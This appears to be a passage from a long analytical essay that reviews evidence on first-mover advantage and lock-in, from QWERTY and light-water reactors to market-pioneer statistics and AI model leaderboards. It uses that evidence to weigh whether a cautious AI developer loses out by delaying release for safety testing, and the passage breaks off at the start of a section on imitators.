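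Other reactor types supplied electricity to a grid before light water did. The Soviet Union connected a small graphite reactor at Obninsk in 1954, and Britain opened its gas-cooled Calder Hall station in 1956, more than a year before Shippingport started up. But light water had a demanding, well-funded early customer in the Navy, which needed a reactor compact enough to fit inside a hull. Compactness matters far less on land. A technology can therefore enter a market after years of refinement for a different purpose.

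Public money added to this head start. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then oversaw American nuclear technology, accounted for about 20% of all federal research and development spending just after World War II and about 10% by the early 1960s. On average, about 40% of the AEC's share went to power reactors. If that average held throughout, power reactors received between 4% and 8% of all federal research and development spending.

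Another policy, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, shifted part of the liability for nuclear accidents to the government. The Department of Energy estimates that this protection was worth at least as much up to 2005 as the AEC spent on civilian power-reactor research between 1954 and 1972, though it calls the figure highly uncertain. The Act also covered other reactor designs, so it doesn't explain why light water beat them. But by relieving reactor owners of some of the cost of an accident, it reduced their incentive to pay for a safer design.

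The evidence that light-water reactors were inferior is weaker than the evidence that they had a head start. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, so they don't need enrichment plants, though the United States already had those from making bombs. Gas-cooled reactors can reach higher temperatures and turn more of their heat into electricity. But engineers built and improved far fewer reactors of these two types, and nobody knows how experience with a few hundred more would have changed their cost and reliability.

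The British government supported gas-cooled reactors, a rival to light water, for decades, yet Dungeness B, the first commercial station of the second generation, took about eighteen years from order to electricity. Britain then chose light water for its next station. France also began with gas-cooled reactors and changed to light water around 1970. Both countries had national pride and large investments at stake, so it is hard to believe that they switched to a plainly worse technology. But both chose after the United States had paid for most of light water's development, so their decisions show which design was cheaper by then, not which would have been better with equal support.

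The strongest evidence that a rival reactor design could have worked comes from Canada, which kept its heavy-water design, ran it successfully and exported it. Canada's experience also shows that market lock-in was incomplete, because a government willing to maintain its own engineers and suppliers could stay outside the standard. For most buyers that was expensive, and power stations last for decades. Cowan makes a good case for path dependence, but serious inefficiency remains unproven.

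### The American atomic monopoly

An atomic bomb, unlike a keyboard or a reactor design, might give one country command over others. The United States tested the first one on 16 July 1945, destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month, and remained the only country with atomic weapons until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Those four years are the closest modern history has come to a trial of decisive strategic advantage.

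Diffusion ended the monopoly sooner than American officials expected. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently passed on information. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test.

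Espionage was probably not the main reason the United States lost its nuclear lead. Historians commonly estimate that it saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb worked, and in August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how its scientists had made one. The Soviet Union had capable physicists of its own. Its greatest difficulty was obtaining uranium and building the plants to turn it into plutonium, and stolen drawings were of limited use for this. Without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted until about 1951.

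The advantage was also much smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. According to declassified figures, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. Crews stored the bombs in parts, and a team of about forty needed roughly two days to assemble one. Only a few dozen bombers could carry them, and those needed bases within reach of Soviet targets. President Harry Truman did not receive a formal account of the stockpile until April 1947.

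Even a larger attack might not have produced surrender. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected the bombing to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but did not believe that it alone would force a surrender. Meanwhile Soviet troops could have advanced into western Europe, where American forces had shrunk rapidly after the war. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a signal, but it relied on an airlift to supply the city.

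Political restraint also mattered. Some public figures, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested using the American nuclear monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Truman's government proposed a plan for international control at the United Nations in 1946 without an ultimatum, and the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Truman also kept the bombs in civilian custody when the armed services asked for them in 1948.

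It is difficult to tell whether the United States held back in those years out of restraint or weakness, because with only nine bombs it had little chance to show what it would do with a much larger arsenal. It had hundreds of weapons soon after the monopoly ended, and many times more than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s, but it still did not attempt conquest. By then, however, the Soviet Union could retaliate, so the later restraint is only partial evidence of how a secure leader would behave.

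The atomic bomb could be a misleadingly comforting example for AI. Owning one bomb does not make the next one easier to invent, so the weapon itself did not help the United States extend its lead, whereas AI that accelerates AI research would help its developer do so. However, software is much easier to copy than a plutonium plant, which would make a lead in AI harder to keep.

The outcome was arguably worse than international control, which governments had discussed, though it is doubtful that they could have reached any agreement. The US nuclear monopoly proved easy to reverse, but nuclear weapons themselves have been hard to eliminate, and more governments have acquired them since.

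### Britain's industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it kept its economic lead until the United States overtook it in the late nineteenth century. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the traditional account, in which a dominant power gains its status through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". These sectors included textiles and steam engines, and later chemicals and electricity.

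Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his review, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz (2024) explains that Ding thinks the most important factor is how widely a country adopts general-purpose technologies, which are those with uses in many sectors. This diffusion from one industry to the next within a country creates a leader's advantage, whereas diffusion between countries, which ended the atomic monopoly, erodes it.

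*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes Ding's historical cases. Britain prospered because its trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped factories mechanise quickly. Later, Germany led in chemical invention, but American firms applied basic chemical processes across many more industries. Machine tools also spread widely through American manufacturing and raised productivity.

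Chang Che of the *New Yorker*, quoted on the book's page at Princeton University Press, reports that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with making the United States the world's leading economy.

Japan is Ding's most useful case, because the leading-sector theory makes the wrong prediction about it. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, including both sides of the videotape contest, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread faster through the American economy, American productivity surged in the 1990s, and Japan did not take the lead despite winning the most visible technological competition of the 1980s.

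A first mover can suffer for having started early. In his article on QWERTY, David cites the economist Thorstein Veblen, who wrote in 1915 of "the penalties of taking the lead". Veblen's example was Britain's small railway wagons. Larger wagons were more efficient, but the sidings, loading equipment and terminals suited the small ones, so no company could gain much by changing its wagons alone. Countries that built railways later could start with larger wagons. Britain's lead was part of the reason it kept the less efficient ones. Its choice of track width has outlived that lead, and more than half of the world's railway track still uses the width that George Stephenson took from the colliery lines of northern England.

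The best objection to Ding's theory is that it identifies winners only after they have won. Drezner is now persuaded by Ding that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he points out that the theory is of little use to a government that cannot tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. If green energy turns out to be more widely useful than AI, for example, a country may need quite different institutions to spread it. In the same roundtable, Wei and Solingen similarly want Ding to specify beforehand which kinds of training and coordination work, instead of inferring this from the countries where diffusion succeeded.

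Ding can partly answer this charge. He tests his argument on a broader set of countries as well as on the great powers, and Wei and Solingen themselves praise the Japanese case as evidence against the rival theory. But their criticism still limits what anyone can predict from three industrial revolutions. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies by replacing workers so quickly that it drives its own diffusion. Ding's mechanism depends on many trained people who can adapt a technology to each industry. If AI systems can do much of that work themselves, the country that invents them first might not have to wait until it has trained enough engineers.

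Ding's argument also offers careful developers only limited reassurance. It makes invention less important, but it favors the country that adopts a technology fastest, so slow deployment could still be a disadvantage. The long timescale does help careful developers. Ding describes a long delay between the arrival of a general-purpose technology and its effect on productivity, and Drezner takes the theory to mean that shifts in power are set in motion decades before they occur. Six months of testing is a small part of a process that lasts for decades, but it would be a much larger part if AI spread through the economy in two or three years.

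### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the winner first? | Did its lead last? | Was it worse than an available rival? | Could anyone reverse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | First on the American market, far from first to be invented | Yes, for more than a century | Unproven, and by a few per cent at most | Yes, cheaply for machines but not for trained typists |
| VHS | No, it followed Betamax by about a year and a half | Yes, until discs replaced tape | No clear difference | Sony could not, but a new technology did |
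| Light-water reactors | First in submarines, but not in civilian power | Yes | Possible but unproven | Yes for a determined government, at high cost |
| American atomic bomb | Yes | The monopoly lasted four years | Arguably worse than international control, if that was achievable | The monopoly ended, but the weapons remain |
| Industrial Britain | Yes | For about a century | Some early equipment was | Yes, other countries overtook it |

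In these five cases, being first was only loosely related to staying ahead, and none is a clear example of a fast mover imposing a much worse, avoidable outcome. But the cases are not a random sample. Economists studied QWERTY and light water reactors because one standard had dominated for so long and seemed open to criticism. They seldom write journal articles about ordinary contests in which a pioneer lost its customers and disappeared.

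Case histories can be badly misleading if historians write more often about early leaders who kept their position. Suppose early leaders keep their position in 100 of 1,000 contests. If historians write about 20 of those contests and only 2 of the others, early leaders will win in 20 of the 22 published cases, or about 91%, when the true rate is 10%.

Case selection can also favor examples in which early leaders lost their lead. Betamax is famous because the pioneer's defeat was surprising, and Ding studied moments when economic leadership was changing hands or seemed about to. David acknowledged in 1985 that his story was "simply illustrative" and could not establish how much of the world works the same way. He counted fifty-one predecessors to Sholes, and hardly anyone has studied why they failed despite starting earlier.

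## Statistical studies of pioneers and experiments on lock-in

To measure how often early leaders keep their position, researchers need a large sample chosen without regard to outcomes. In the 1980s, marketing scholars thought they had found one in databases covering hundreds of businesses, and their first results strongly favoured pioneers.

### The early results

The best-known database was PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), in which managers reported on their own businesses. Robinson and Fornell (1985), in *Sources of Market Pioneer Advantage in Consumer Goods Industries*, used it to compare 371 businesses. Pioneers held 29% of their markets on average, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. Robinson repeated the comparison in 1988 with 1,209 industrial businesses and found average shares of 29%, 21% and 15%.

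Urban and colleagues (1986), in *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, reached a similar result with different data. They studied 82 brands in 24 categories of consumer goods, then checked their model against another 47 brands in 12 categories. With advertising and product positioning held equal, the second brand to enter could expect 71% of the pioneer's share, the third 58% and the fourth 51%. Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban (1995), in *Order of Market Entry*, later gave a simple rule for this pattern, in which a brand's share is the pioneer's share divided by the square root of the brand's position in the order of entry.

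Pioneers did even better in some individual industries. *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994) cites average pioneer shares of 51% in seven cigarette markets and 63% in 29 American drug markets after the patents had expired. Rivals still held a substantial share on average, so these figures don't show a winner-take-all pattern. The advantage was smaller for everyday goods. If Harrow and Linden made furniture polish, Urban and colleagues' model would give Harrow 58.5% of the market and Linden 41.5%.

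### Counting the pioneers that failed

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, distrusted both databases because each covered only surviving businesses and relied on a single person in a firm to report when it had entered the market. PIMS also asked businesses whether they were "one of the pioneers", and 52% said they were, including some that competed directly with each other.

Golder and Tellis instead used old magazines and books, preferring accounts that reporters had written while each market was young. The restaurant trade shows why such accounts matter. In the 1960s the magazine *Financial World* praised Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains, a description that a modern reader would guess referred to McDonald's.

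They gathered material on about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and in 36 of these they could identify the first firm to sell the product. Seventeen were fairly recent consumer categories, twelve came from a well-known list of long-lasting market leaders, and seven had famous pioneers. Including the last two groups would, if anything, have favored pioneers. They counted a brand as a failure when it stopped selling under its original name.

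| Group | Average market share | Failed | Leading the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described pioneers in PIMS | 29% | Survivors only | Almost half |
| First sellers in Golder and Tellis | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| First sellers that survived | 19% | None, by definition | 21% |
| Early leaders in Golder and Tellis | 28% | 8% | 53% |

The second and third rows show the effect of survivor bias. Of the 36 first sellers, 17 had failed and so had a market share of zero. The average share across all 36 was 10%. Leaving out the 17 failures raises the average to 19%, which accounts for nearly half of the gap between 10% and the PIMS figure.

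Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to firms being wrongly identified as pioneers. A manager whose company has dominated a market for decades may believe it was first. Golder and Tellis therefore looked at early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These firms held 28% of their markets, almost the same as the "pioneers" in PIMS, but on average they had entered 13 years after the first seller. In categories that began after the Second World War, the delay was five years.

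The same confusion affects the list of long-lasting leaders that *Advertising Age* published in 1983. Marketing scholars have cited it as proof of a pioneer's advantage because 19 of 25 brands that led their categories in 1923 still led sixty years later. But a brand that led in 1923 had not necessarily been first. Hershey, for example, started selling chocolate in 1903, 61 years after Whitman's. Golder and Tellis also describe the list as a select group of categories with stable market shares, so it exaggerates how long leads usually last.

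### Disputes over the failures

Robinson and colleagues replied that some of these failed pioneers had never properly entered their markets. Golder and Tellis name Trommer's Red Letter as the pioneer of light beer, which a small Brooklyn brewer launched in 1961 and withdrew after about six weeks. Robinson and colleagues prefer Miller Lite, the first light beer with national distribution, which appeared in 1975. They also define some markets more narrowly, separating plain-paper copiers from machines that needed coated paper, and chocolate bars from one-pound blocks. These changes raise the number of pioneers still leading their markets from four to twelve out of 36.

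Robinson and Urban had written the early studies and so had results to defend, but the objection is reasonable, because six weeks of sales by a local brewer is a poor test of what a head start is worth. However, their remedy of counting only firms that reached a competitive scale excludes pioneers that failed before then, which brings back some of the survivor bias. Golder and Tellis had also warned that if researchers can divide markets finely enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own subcategory and nobody can refute the theory. Robinson and colleagues themselves note that when Xerox launched its copier, even industry experts did not foresee plain-paper copying as a separate market, and a definition that becomes clear only after a firm has won cannot help another decide whether to hurry.

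The comparison between pioneers and early leaders is also unfair because Golder and Tellis selected early leaders that had already succeeded. The leaders' 8% failure rate is therefore weak evidence about the prospects of an ordinary second or third entrant. A fair test would follow both pioneers and typical followers from the start. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Robinson at Purdue University, did this for industrial goods. For incremental improvements on existing products, 184 pioneers survived significantly more often than 298 early followers, but for really new products, 55 pioneers survived no more often than 101 early followers. The result for really new products is more relevant to a transformative technology, although that sample is so small that the study could have missed a modest difference.

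*Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (VanderWerf and Mahon, 1997) tested whether a study's methods predicted its conclusion. Studies that measured success by market share were much more likely to find an advantage than those that used profit or survival. Studies were also more likely to find one if they ignored the entrants' competitive strength or sampled from individually selected industries. Studies that avoided all these questionable practices would find an advantage no more often than expected by chance.

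However, they found little evidence that leaving out failed firms affected the conclusion. This can be reconciled with the arithmetic above, because omitting failures raises the average share of both pioneers and followers. It can therefore greatly exaggerate the share a pioneer should expect, with little change to the difference between the two groups. Survivor bias is a bigger problem for a developer estimating how well it will do by going first than for one comparing going first with going second.

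### Profits, and how long they last

Market share is also a poor measure of success, since a firm can buy it at a loss. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, looked at profits instead. They confirmed that pioneers enjoy stronger demand, but found that pioneers' higher costs more than offset this advantage for both consumer and industrial goods. Pioneers made more money than later entrants for about the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. The exceptions were pioneers with some combination of patent protection, a strong market position and customers who learned little from experience, and a pioneer with all three could stay ahead in profit.

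Boulding and Christen used PIMS, so their pioneers were also survivors. Their result is still a problem for both sides of the argument about AI. An advantage that becomes a handicap after 14 years is not lock-in, but it would last long enough to matter if the important decisions about AI are made in the first ten.

They also argue that researchers must treat a firm's decision to enter early as a consequence of its other qualities. The 1985 data already suggested this. Once Robinson and Fornell adjusted for product quality, price, advertising, promotion and the number of competitors, the effect of being first on market share was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that being first is worthless. A pioneer may have a better product because it has had longer to improve it, and adjusting for quality would then remove part of the benefit of being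 first. The true effect of timing is probably between the raw and adjusted estimates.

Most of the evidence indicates that pioneers' advantages fade. Huff and Robinson, in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (1994), studied surviving brands in 34 categories of frequently purchased goods. A longer head start gave the pioneer a larger advantage, but second entrants had caught up in market share after more than two decades. Rivals also arrive sooner than they once did. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

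Leads fade faster where the technology keeps changing. In Golder and Tellis's sample, 67% of pioneers in durable goods failed, against 28% in nondurables such as soap and soft drinks, which they attributed to faster technological change in durables. In *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (2002), Bohlmann and colleagues found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where later entrants could use much better technology. Pioneers did better where customers wanted variety and worse where they mainly wanted quality. UCLA Anderson Review describes a later study of European mobile phone companies, in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

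Samsung's memory chips are a counterexample. Samsung led successive generations of chips by reinvesting the high profits it earned early in each one, when it had little competition. A pioneer can therefore turn a series of short leads into a long one if the profits from each lead fund the next. A company that sells AI systems and spends the revenue on training their successors would be following the same strategy.

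Network effects do not reliably protect pioneers either. Lieberman and Montgomery report a study of 45 office products and consumer durables in which stronger network effects generally shortened pioneers' survival, perhaps because customers waited to see which product would become the standard. But stronger network effects lengthened survival for large pioneers and for those with radical or technologically intense products. The leading AI developers and their products fit this description reasonably well.

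The business statistics support the idea that speed brings a lead in market share, at least for firms that survive, but they count against the idea that the lead usually lasts. None of the products studied helped design its own successor, as an AI system might. The statistics also provide little evidence on whether a careful developer must match the pace, because firms entered late for many reasons and the researchers did not record whether safety testing was one of them. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it. Linden could copy that strategy only if its investors would pay for six months of tests and then for an expensive launch.

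### Technology in 1500 and income today

Advantages that fade within decades in a product market might last far longer between societies. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) compiled data on the technologies people used in the territories of today's countries in 1000 BC, at the start of the Christian era and in 1500. For 1500, they checked for 24 technologies, including firearms, ocean-going ships, the magnetic compass, paper and steel, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1.

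Places with more advanced technology in 1500 tend to have higher incomes today. Differences in technology in 1500 statistically account for 78% of the present income gap between western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. The link is stronger when Comin and colleagues follow populations instead of territories, for instance by matching most Australians to Europe's technology in 1500. They favour the explanation that each technology a society already uses makes the next one cheaper to adopt.

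The study measures how much technology a society used, not whether it developed that technology first. Paper, printing, gunpowder and the compass all came from China, and western Europe scored well in 1500 partly because it had adopted other people's inventions. In the terms of Ding's argument about great powers, the study measures diffusion.

A correlation over five centuries also cannot separate the effect of early technology from that of whatever produced it. Climate, disease, crops, trade routes and political institutions could all have raised both technology in 1500 and income today. European states also used ships and guns to seize land and enslave people, so part of the modern income gap may reflect what technological leaders chose to do with their lead. That part would be relevant to AI because it concerns a leader's power over others, but the overall correlation does not measure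 its size.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002) found the opposite pattern among former European colonies. Places that were more urban in 1500, which suggests they were richer, tend to be poorer today. *Reversal of Fortune* attributes this to the institutions Europeans set up, which were more exploitative where there was already a large population to exploit. Both results can be true, because many colonies that are now rich were resettled by Europeans. But territories evidently did not keep an early advantage once an outside power had changed their institutions.

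Neighbouring countries resemble one another, so studies in this field that compare a hundred countries have far fewer than a hundred independent observations. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, re-examined 27 studies that linked modern outcomes to the distant past. In most of them, he could replace the historical variable with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map, and the fit often improved. The association that Comin and colleagues found may well survive this check, since it is large and has a plausible mechanism, but its apparent precision is doubtful. Their work is suggestive evidence that technological leads can last for centuries, but it does not estimate how much it matters to be first by six months, or even by fifty years.

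### Running the same market eight times

Historical correlations are hard to interpret because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by building a small market and running it several times. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, they invited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, to a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it free.

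The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group, people chose songs without information about other visitors, so their downloads measured each song's appeal. In the other eight, people could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. All eight started with the same songs and no downloads, so any large difference between their download rankings had to come from chance differences in early choices and their order.

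When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the charts differed more from group to group. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over the screen. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that the song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 for appeal but finished first in one group and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five, though the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

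This is among the cleanest demonstrations of path dependence, and it supports Arthur's prediction that small early events can decide between rivals of similar merit. It bears on whether an early lead brings influence over what everyone else gets, but a follow-up is more useful for judging whether the result is hard to reverse. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed some of 12,207 new participants an inverted chart that listed the least popular songs as the most popular. For many songs the false ranking partly came true. But the very best songs climbed back over time, and people in the deceived groups downloaded fewer songs overall.

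Van de Rijt (2019) re-examined experiments of this kind in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and concluded that markets that start by favouring an inferior option usually correct themselves. Krumme and colleagues (2012) found a likely reason in the original data. The download counts strongly influenced which songs people tried but had little effect on whether they then downloaded them, so people could still judge a song for themselves even when it had an early lead.

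That safeguard would be weaker for AI safety. A listener can judge a song within a minute, but a customer may use Harrow's system for a month without seeing any sign of a rare and dangerous fault. In other respects the experiment makes catching up look too difficult, because the songs could not improve and the bands could not cut prices, advertise or copy one another. It also omits switching costs and network effects, since nobody's enjoyment of a song depended on other people having the same file.

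### Trying to create a QWERTY in the laboratory

Hossain and Morgan (2009) included network effects in their lock-in experiment, *The Quest for QWERTY*. Players in small groups repeatedly chose between two competing platforms and earned more when they met others on the same one. One platform was better for everybody if everybody used it. The experimenters gave the inferior platform a head start by making it the only one available at first.

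The groups moved to the superior platform, though they could easily have fallen into a coordination trap of the kind David describes. Hossain and Morgan had set out to find lasting dominance by an inferior product and failed to produce it. This counts against the claim that a bad early choice becomes hard to reverse, at least when the people affected can see a better alternative.

The size of the groups probably helped. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a harsher game in which everyone's earnings depended on the least cooperative player. Groups of 14 to 16 people quickly fell to the worst stable outcome, while most pairs who played together repeatedly reached the best one. If each player independently has a 90% chance of switching, the chance that all of a player's partners switch is 73% in a group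 of four but only 21% in a group of sixteen. Few real networks need every member to switch, but a company whose suppliers, customers and staff all use the old system still takes a much bigger risk by switching than a player in a group of four.

A committed minority can change a convention that a group has already settled on. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola and colleagues (2018) paid online groups of 20 to 30 people to agree on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added people instructed to insist on a different one. This minority could overturn the convention when it made up about a quarter of the group. Careful AI developers and their customers might likewise change an industry standard without being a majority, though the minority in the experiment had no competitors to undercut them while they held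 out.

In the laboratory, Hossain and Morgan's players could also easily see which platform had better payoffs and switch to it. They had no staff to retrain, and no incumbent could lower its price or block their exit. Their result suggests that a head start and a network effect are not necessarily enough to trap people. It does not show what happens when the harm falls on people outside the network, who cannot choose a platform.

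### AI that learns from its own users

In all these studies, people choose between products while their tastes stay mostly their own. An AI system that talks with millions of people might also change what they believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He, Chugh and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examines a possible feedback loop in which language models trained on what people write repeat common beliefs back to users, who become more confident in them and write accordingly. Developers then train the next models on that writing.

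The danger is that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a thousand people separately estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and by bad luck their estimates average 90. An AI system trained on their writing reports 90. Anyone who takes this as independent confirmation becomes more confident in 90, even though nobody has made a new observation, and the next version of the system learns from a population that is still wrong but more confident. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, people's own observations eventually correct the error if people and the AI have little trust in each other, but above a threshold of trust the whole group can settle on a false belief.

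They then tested the idea in simulations where language models played users and an AI adviser that learned from those users. The range of opinions narrowed over repeated rounds. They also measured the variety of concepts in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that real users of a free chatbot service had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in 2023 and early 2024. They found sudden, lasting drops in variety after the service moved to new versions of the models.

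The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but language models playing users may agree with an adviser more readily than people do. The chat data come from real people but are harder to interpret. A drop in variety after a new release fits the hypothesis, but would also appear if the new version attracted different users or if people began using it for fewer kinds of tasks. What people type to a chatbot is an imperfect record of their beliefs, and the data include no comparison group without access to AI. None of this evidence shows that anyone adopted a false belief and could not be talked out of it.

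Controlled experiments provide firmer evidence for part of the loop. *How Human-AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of studies with 1,401 participants. In one, people looked briefly at arrays of faces and judged whether they were more sad or more happy overall. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias. An algorithm trained on their answers did so about 65% of the time, and new participants who worked with the algorithm became more biased themselves. People who worked with other people did not show the same amplification. So a bias can grow as it passes from people to a machine and back, at least over one short cycle and for judgements on which people have no strong views.

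AI can also loosen firmly held beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against it. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Together with the face experiment, this suggests that the direction of AI's influence depends a good deal on what developers train and instruct a system to do.

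This work bears on two of the five steps, whether a leader's choices shape what everyone else gets and whether those choices become hard to reverse. It has little to do with speed, because if training on users entrenches their beliefs, a careful developer that trains on its users will entrench them too, whether it releases first or last. Being first would matter if the earliest widely used system filled the internet with text that all its successors learned from, so that Linden's model picked up Harrow's biases. Six months of testing would not remove those biases unless Linden knew what to look for. Qiu and colleagues did not compare early developers with late ones. Testing whether being first matters in this way would require data on how rival companies' models influence one another through the text their users publish.

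## Leads, imitation and switching in the AI market

The products in those statistics could not help design their successors, so we need separate evidence for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of language models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

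### Short leads for models, longer ones for companies

The seven-week figure overstates how quickly rivals overtake one another, because Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch says that several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

It also counts leads by model instead of by company, so a developer that improves on its own best model ends one lead and starts another. A company that released a better model every month would shorten the average lead even if no rival ever caught it. When OpenAI's o1 reached the top, it replaced the company's own o1-mini, and together the two models led for 194 days. From 10 June 2025 to late June 2026, an OpenAI model had the top Epoch score for all but about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

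However, OpenAI's lead that year was small. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.6 and 155.9, respectively. In June, seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of its score.

By November 2026 Anthropic had moved ahead. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174. Epoch has adopted a new statistical method for the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so this score may not be directly comparable with the 161 reported in June. Fable 5.2 also passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google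 and OpenAI, all released between 9 and 18 November.

### How far behind the free models are

A customer who doesn't need the best model can often use an open-weight one instead. Epoch AI measured how far these models trail by taking the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 and finding the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better than that model. The gap averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

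That test is lenient because it treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. The average difference of eight ECI points supports the longer figure. The top score rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and at that rate eight points take about six months.

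Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also don't release some of their best models.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warns against applying its results to other capabilities. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart,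 judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two results from the autumn of 2026. Epoch has not replaced its overall estimate since May.

| Source and date | What it compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
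| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The later figures are larger, but they come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap is widening. A lead of four to seven months over free competitors is a fair summary of 2026.

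This is close to the length of Linden's safety tests. If Linden holds back a finished frontier model for six months, customers may be able to download one nearly as good by the time Linden's goes on sale. But Linden's researchers could work on the next model during those months, so the delay need not set its research back by six months. Linden could also sell the tested model for uses where reliability matters more than capability.

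Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. AISI points out that after release, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. An imitator months behind the leader can therefore make permanently available a capability that the leader had kept under control.

### How imitators catch up

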